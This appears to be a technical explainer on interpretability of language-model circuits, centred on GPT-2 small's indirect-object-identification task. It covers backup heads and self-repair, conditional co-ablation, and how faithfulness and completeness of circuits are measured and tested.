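Head 10.6 is one of the backups. In a normal run, it gives the right name an attention weight of 0.29 but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, its contribution rose to 0.21.

It isn't clear what the backups detect. When McDougall and colleagues removed the predicted name's unembedding direction from the change reaching later heads' queries, most backups responded much as before, so they must be reading something other than the name itself from the name movers' output.

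The eight backups also behave differently from one another in a normal run. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the subject. The paper suggests that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because self-repair also occurs in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

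Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation called iterative inference. Under this hypothesis, each layer corrects remaining errors in the answer represented in the residual stream, so if one head doesn't supply the name, a later one will. In support, they note that the backups move names on some ordinary text without any ablation. The backups also start moving names on IOI when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate for ablated previous-token or induction heads, although this is only an informal observation.

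### Repair without a backup component

The final LayerNorm can hide damage even if no later head or MLP reacts, because it enlarges what is left when a deletion shrinks the residual stream. If S and S′ are its divisors before and after the deletion, the change in a token's logit is:

```
change in logit  =  (S/S′ − 1) · original logit  +  (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect
```

Suppose the logit is 15, the deleted head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

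Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because they capped each token's share between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. It is also based on the logit of a single token, and a change in scale usually affects a single logit much more than a logit difference.

MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

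However, the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons shifted slightly, and their effects largely cancelled out. The total repair also varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that deleting a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

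### Standing opposition instead of a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this variety follows one rule. In their view, a compensating component opposes another component even before a deletion, in proportion to that component's signal, rather than switching on afterward, and deleting the other component removes this opposition.

They tested this by changing the signal gradually. On prompts that ask whether a statement is true, they found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to different strengths λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false partner, and −1 is the partner's value. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right answer, and fitted a line:

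```
contribution of r  =  own  +  γ · λ
```

For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in a normal run, 0.5 when λ is 0 and 2.5 when λ is −1. If we measured only the normal run and λ = −1, the component would appear to have switched from a negative contribution to a positive one. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the altered neurons could affect 81 directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, but the response levelled off beyond −1, so the rule has limits. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation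 that was checked, compared with an earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures don't directly conflict, because the tasks, components and metrics differ too much.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this view. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and measured how much further the logit difference fell, on average, when they deleted one backup. The fall grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. "Dormant" is therefore a simplification for the IOI backups, which always have a small effect that grows steadily as the name movers weaken. Measuring that growth requires changing the name movers, because a normal run gives only one point on the line.

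### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, such as the name movers. The method then deletes every other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows:

```
growth(u)  =  E(effect of deleting u, primary set gone)  −  E(effect of deleting u, primary set in place)

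E(v)  =  average over prompts of  Σ_i p_i · (v_i − v̄)²
```

Here v_i is the change in token i's logit, p_i is the normal model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes under those probabilities. Shifting all logits equally changes neither E nor the softmax output, and tokens with low probability under the normal model get little weight. Computing E doesn't require the correct answer.

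A model with two candidate heads shows what the subtraction achieves. The primary component P, the backup B and an irrelevant component N all output 1, and deletion sets an output to 0. The wrong name's logit is always 0, and the right name's is:

```
logit of the right name  =  2 · [ P + (1 − P) · B ]
```

| Deleted | Logit of the right name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| N | 2 |
| P | 2 |
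| P and N | 2 |
| P and B | 0 |

If these two names are the whole vocabulary, the normal model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With P gone, deleting B changes the right name's logit by 2, so E is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2² = 0.42. With P in place, deleting B does nothing. B's growth score is therefore 0.42, and N's is 0.

On the intact model, B and N both have an activation of 1, and deleting either one alone changes nothing. The gradient with respect to B is 2 · (1 − P), which is zero while P is 1, and the gradient with respect to N is always zero. Any score based only on a component's own activation, deletion effect and gradient therefore ranks B and N equally.

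The argument doesn't rule out methods that compare components or read their weights. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers. This ranking found the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, without ablating anything.

When there are several primary components, the growth score also captures interactions that testing pairs would miss, such as a backup that matters only after two name movers are ablated. On IOI, computing it takes 283 model runs beyond the normal one, while measuring every pair would take 567.

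### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of deleting each head, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of deleting each head, name movers gone | 0.758 |
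| Activity that tracks the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The comparison with 0.665 somewhat favors the new method because these tests replaced outputs with zeros. When averages were used instead, single deletions on the intact model reached 0.753 and conditional co-ablation reached 0.974. Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with a high AUC can still place many other heads near the top. The top eight included four of the backups, and the top 20 included about six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, but division becomes unstable when a head's normal effect is close to zero.

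The results depend on deleting the right heads first. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Deleting these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backups aren't just heads that react to any damage of that size. The method still works with a partial set, since deleting one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

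The researchers also tested whether the top eight heads carried out the repair. They deleted the name movers and held these eight heads at their outputs from the normal run, so that the heads couldn't react. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads, though the results for random heads varied a lot. The larger drop for the new list suggests that some of its other four heads also take part in the repair.

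The researchers also checked whether adding the heads to a circuit made it react to damage as the full model does. They deleted the name movers from both and compared how far the logit difference fell. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap between the two, which they call incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. But choosing heads by their effect after the deletion, without subtracting their normal effect, reduced the gap to 0.18, even though that list contained only one known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right heads.

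The method does less well when tested by deleting the chosen heads along with the name movers. On average, a prompt's logit difference was 0.99 away from its value after deleting the known backups instead, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The method finds part of the backup group and some heads with other roles.

Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker still. In 11 of 12 tests on GPT-2 small, growth scores agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by conditional co-ablation mattered more for induction than random heads. But the best attribution method applied to the intact model did about as well on average, so conditional co-ablation has so far shown a clear advantage over such methods only on IOI.

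### A task with no compact backup

Some circuits may have no backup components. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. Using EAP-IG, they found circuits that recovered at least 85% of this preference in GPT-2 small and in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

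They then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the graph for another. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the preference in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement recovered 2% to 6%.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Backup name movers rely on the same earlier heads as the name movers, so removing the entire IOI circuit would probably disable them too. A search after such a removal can find only a backup that is entirely separate from the circuit. Removing 20 edges leaves much more of the model available to compensate, yet almost none of the preference survived. However, the edge from the input to the first MLP ranked near the top, so these edges may be a bottleneck that any alternative would also need. Punzo and colleagues note that there could still be a backup spread over many edges, or one that only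 a different search objective would find.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows signs of the opposite. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. This suggests that, without the freezing, unaltered heads started attending to "Sally" in place of the altered ones, much as the backup name movers do. The researchers left a closer study of this compensation for later work.

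### Checking a circuit for backups

These results suggest the following procedure, with figures from IOI where they are available:

1. **Delete a whole role at once.** Take all the components that do one job, such as the three name movers, and replace their outputs with averages or values from matched prompts. Zeros change the size of the residual stream more and so cause more repair by LayerNorm.
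2. **Compare the damage with the direct contribution.** Heads that supplied 2.52 cost only 0.28 when deleted, which signals heavy compensation. If the two numbers are close, there is little repair of the direct effect to explain. For components that act mainly through later ones, skip this comparison and go on to step 4.
3. **Freeze the LayerNorm scales and repeat.** Any compensation that disappears needs no backup component. On IOI, the backups kept 81% of their growth, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.
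4. **Rank the remaining components by growth.** Include MLPs or groups of neurons, since heads may not do all the repair. Run the same ranking after deleting unrelated components that cause similar damage, and distrust any candidate that ranks highly both times.
5. **Look at each candidate's direct contribution before and after.** A rise from −1 to −0.3 points to a head or neuron that suppresses less. A rise from 0.07 to 0.21, as in head 10.6, points to a backup that copies more.
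6. **Hold the candidates at their normal outputs while the role is missing.** If they carry out the repair, the logit difference should fall further than it does with random components held fixed.
7. **Delete the role and the candidates together.** A joint effect well above the sum of the separate ones, such as 1.30 against 0.67, confirms that they cover for each other.
8. **Add the candidates to the deleted set and search again.** With all eleven name movers and backups gone, GPT-2 small still favours the right name by 1.27, so the known backups are not the last components that can do the job. Stop when a new round finds nothing that does better than random components in steps 6 and 7.

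## Judging whether the circuit is right

GPT-2 small still favours the right name even when every known name mover and backup head is removed. A circuit can therefore match the model on normal prompts without containing everything the model could use. *Interpretability in the Wild* scored the IOI circuit on three criteria: faithfulness (whether it performs like the model), completeness (whether it contains all the parts the model uses) and minimality (whether it needs every part it contains).

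### The IOI circuit's scores

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and every other head outputs its mean value. M is the full model, K is a set of heads to remove, and v is a single head in the circuit:

```
faithfulness gap       =  | F(M) − F(C) |

incompleteness for K   =  | F(M without K) − F(C without K) |

minimality score of v  =  | F(C without K) − F(C without K and v) |
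```

A faithful circuit has a small gap. A complete circuit has small incompleteness for every set K of its own heads. In a minimal circuit, every head has a large minimality score for at least one K.

The sets K account for redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, and either chain alone gives a score of 1. A circuit with only one chain has no faithfulness gap, but when that chain is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, so the circuit's incompleteness is 1. A circuit with both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because if K is one chain, removing any head from the other lowers the score from 1 to 0.

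The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets K. The researchers tried ten random sets, sets containing every head in one role, such as all the name movers, and ten sets built by greedy search to maximize incompleteness. They compared the circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads.

| Test | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
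|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap (full model scores 3.56) | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random sets and whole roles | Small | Much larger |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |
| Smallest minimality score | About 1% of 3.56 | – |

The 26-head circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. The 13-head circuit comes closer to the full difference but is a worse explanation, so anyone comparing the two on faithfulness alone would choose the wrong one.

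The IOI circuit failed the greedy search test. The search found an incompleteness of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's whole logit difference. The sets of heads responsible mixed different roles, and the researchers couldn't explain them. The minimality result is also weaker than it sounds, because a score of 1% is a logit difference of only about 0.04, and the researchers could choose a different set K for each head to bring out its effect.

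### A majority vote

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use voting to show how a set of paths can be sufficient but incomplete. Suppose five identical components vote, and the model outputs the majority's answer. All five vote yes on the original prompt and no on the counterfactual one. A researcher claims that only three of them matter and feeds the counterfactual prompt to the other two:

| | Full model | Claimed circuit |
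|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 5 yes, 0 no: yes | 3 yes, 2 no: yes |
| Two of the three claimed voters also get the counterfactual | 3 yes, 2 no: yes | 1 yes, 4 no: no |

The first row is a path-patching test, and the claim passes perfectly. Any three voters would pass, as would all five, but someone who prefers small circuits would choose three. The second row is a completeness test, which shows that the claim leaves out some voters.

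In a real model, several related heuristics might feed a function with a maximum output. A few strong ones can push the function close to that maximum, so adding the rest to the circuit barely improves its score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore advise treating their measure, the average unexplained effect, only as evidence that a circuit is sufficient.

### Testing what each node represents

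A complete list of heads still doesn't show what information each one carries. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests claims about that information too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case, in which the researcher makes no claim about what a node represents. The full test works roughly as follows:

1. State what each node represents, for example "whether the repeated name came first or second".
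2. Replace the node's output with its output on another prompt for which that statement has the same value.
3. Do the same for the node's inputs, with a separate replacement prompt for each, and continue back to the tokens. Inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any prompt.
4. Compare the output with the original. If the explanation is right, it should barely change.

The earlier experiment on the S-inhibition heads amounts to a version of this test. If these heads carry only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between prompts that have different names in the same places. Swapping them lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so position alone leaves nearly a third of the effect unexplained. Ordinary path patching would not have swapped these outputs, so it would have missed this gap.

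Passing the test doesn't show what a node represents. On every IOI prompt, the repeated name is also the name that isn't the answer, so no swap between IOI prompts can show whether a head detects that a name is repeated or that it isn't the answer.

Causal scrubbing also needs many more prompts than path patching, and it treats every path separately, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

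### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit's 87% depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the settings and rescored the same circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
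| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of means | Lower, though statistically clear only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that repeat the first name | Higher than with prompts that repeat the second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

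The original study describes its circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions. The test that best fits this description ablates edges and treats each position separately. Under this test, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made the original researchers much less confident, and might have led them to choose different edges.

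The score depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing or average the ratios afterward. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, which gives a score of 98%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Dividing by a number close to zero probably also explains why a few real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

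Even without those outliers, the scores vary widely, with the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

Miller and colleagues explain why ACDC recovered the circuits of two small compiled transformers with zero ablation but not with values from corrupted prompts. In one of these models, an edge from the input to a head carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. When they worked out the correct circuits for values from corrupted prompts, ACDC and two older methods recovered them perfectly.

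"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" concludes that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. If ablated activations are set to zero, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include the components that make the model predict a name rather than some other word. If they are instead replaced with their means over prompts containing three different names, the circuit doesn't need those components, because the means already lead the model to predict a name.

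### Hypothesis tests and guarantees

Even with fixed settings, it isn't obvious what counts as a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced judgements such as "87% is high" with statistical tests. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
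- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new edges.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the four completes docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions.

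| Test | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Induction | Two compiled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Independence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Minimality | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The minimality failure is compatible with the earlier IOI result because the two tests differed. The 2022 study tested whether each head could matter after some other heads were removed. Shi and colleagues tested edges with the rest of the circuit intact, so a redundant edge looks unnecessary. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits from trained models made little difference to how well those circuits approximated the model.

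The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest passes. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier.

Shi and colleagues also offer a less demanding test, which checks whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. They found that the circuits from trained models, though not ideal, were far from random.

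A statistical test only supports claims about prompts like the ones sampled. Proving that a circuit always works would require checking every possible input, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider infeasible for large networks. But a researcher could run a small model on every prompt in a narrow dataset such as IOI, where 100 names, 15 templates and two name orders give 297,000 prompts before counting places and objects.

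*All Circuits Lead to Rome* states that, for a single prompt, if the model's top logit leads the next by 3 and the circuit changes every logit by less than 1.5, the top answer can't change. Extending this guarantee to unseen prompts requires a limit on how much the circuit can change the logits on those prompts, which measurements on a sample don't provide.

### Two edge sets that share 4% of their edges

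Another circuit might pass the same tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed how common this can be in very small networks trained on Boolean functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team listed every candidate explanation and found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

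*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (May 2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. The researchers used DiscoGP, the mask-training method that rewards circuits for doing the task and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one set of edges, they searched again with a penalty for reusing them. They set all other edges to zero and counted a prompt as correct if the right name scored higher than the wrong one.

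On IOI, this produced set A with 1,158 edges and set B with 1,289. Both were correct on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

The paper argues that such sets are already active side by side in the normal model, unlike backups, which take over after damage. But with either A or B removed, the model was correct only about 46% of the time, roughly chance. Removing A still leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, so the two mechanisms aren't independent, or the roughly 30,000 other edges interfere with B, so it works only because pruning has disabled most of the model.

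The two sets also use many of the same components. A connects 68% of the graph's nodes and B connects 73%. Of the nodes in at least one set, 64% are in both. Random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%, so the overlap is high mostly because each set uses so many nodes.

Twenty searches with the penalty found sets averaging 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. The researchers read this as evidence against a common core. However, twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly share no edges, and the model was still correct on more than 90% of prompts with those 11 edges alone.

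### A three-edge circuit that solves IOI

Starting from the 11 edges, the researchers found a circuit with only three:

```
input  →  MLP 0  →  values of head 10.7  →  logits
```

It is correct on 86.7% of IOI prompts. This is surprising, because head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally work against the right answer.

The likely reason is zero ablation. With no input to its queries or keys, head 10.7 should attend equally to every position. It lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it lowers a name's logit once for each time the name occurs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", it lowers the logit for "Mary" twice and the logit for "John" once, which leaves "John" with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, unlike the intact model. Ablation can therefore produce a circuit that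 is accurate but doesn't work the way the model does.

Removing these three edges from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned the edges from new searches, they found no circuit that was correct on more than 80% of prompts. They still found accurate circuits under the same ban when they searched on each name order separately, and they took this as evidence that even this core is dispensable. But within one name order, the answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could, for example, copy the first name every time without detecting which name repeats.

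The choice of score matters too. The researchers repeated the IOI search with Edge Pruning, using two training objectives and several random seeds:

| Training objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges common to all runs | Edges in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right answer | 6.4% | 35 | 644 |
| Match the model's whole output distribution | 34.0% | 226 | 787 |

Circuits became far more alike when they had to match more of the model's behaviour, so some of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit comes from using a weak test of success.

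The paper also gives a counting argument for why many circuits should exist. A graph with 40 edges has about 1.4 × 10^11 circuits that keep exactly 20 of them. If we round the logit difference on each of five prompts to one of 100 values, there are only 10^10 possible results, so at least two circuits must give the same rounded results on all five prompts. With a sixth prompt, there are more possible results than circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match.

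The full proof leaves out LayerNorm and assumes that the edges' effects are additive. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while the proof assumes that they agree with the full model.

### Different edges, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether different circuits compute different things. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models under five conditions, four with words of a particular frequency level and one with mixed frequencies. Three runs for each model and condition gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

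Repeating a search changed the circuit almost as much as using different words did. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency level shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different levels.

To test the edges unique to one condition, the researchers added them to the edges that all five conditions share and measured the gain in accuracy:

```
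transfer efficiency  =  average gain on the other conditions  /  gain on the edges' own condition
```

In Pythia-1.4B, these edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The results also show that requiring edges to appear in every condition can miss much of a shared core. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. If a model has several interchangeable routes for the same signal, each search may keep a different one, and keeping only the edges common to all searches then discards every route.

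A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, whereas circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79%. Transfer efficiency was about −6%. These results indicate that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

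The researchers also swapped residual-stream vectors between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best in late layers (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), where the vector may already contain the answer.

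A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. Neither experiment could detect differences in the token positions where an edge is used, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions at once.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies show that a search returns one workable set of edges among many, but they differ on why. Bayat Makou and colleagues list three possible reasons: the search is unstable, many small subgraphs can express the same computation, or the model has several independent mechanisms. They found direct evidence for the first two. Their results are compatible with the third but don't demonstrate it.

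*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues for several mechanisms but never tests whether parts of one edge set can replace parts of another. It also used a different model, zero ablation and an easier standard of success. In IOI, the correct name only had to outscore one other name, while in the copying task the target had to outscore every other token in the vocabulary.

The evidence for separate mechanisms in the normal model is therefore weak, and the 11 shared edges fit a common core better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Still, the three-edge circuit shows why we shouldn't assume that every accurate circuit works the same way. Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently from each other, and either could be accurate without working like the model.

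### What a report of a circuit should contain

A faithfulness score means little without the settings behind it, so a report should state them along with the metric. Miller and colleagues list six settings: how finely the graph is divided, whether the test ablates nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement values, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether the test ablates the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. The test should also be repeated with a second kind of replacement value, which might have exposed the three-edge IOI circuit immediately.

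The final score should come from prompts that were not used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 70% of their prompts for the search, 15% for choosing ACDC's threshold and 15% for the final test. They recommend running at least three independent searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Results should include the spread of scores across prompts as well as the average.

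A circuit can be compared with random circuits of the same size. Each of the 75 copying circuits beat 100 random ones, but this test is easy to pass because randomly chosen edges often don't connect the input to the output. Random circuits built from complete paths are a harder comparison. If the search trained masks, training masks the same way on a network with random weights gives another baseline.

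Finally, the explanation should predict the result of an experiment that wasn't used to find it. The researchers tested the IOI circuit this way by adding a sentence to the prompts. Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they expected a second mention of the indirect object to confuse GPT-2 small, and it did. An extra mention of the subject served as a control. The researchers admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of the indirect object, which their explanation doesn't cover. A more specific prediction is more convincing, such as the prediction that Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer "Sacramento" after its Texas features were swapped for California features. Few rival explanations would have predicted that answer.
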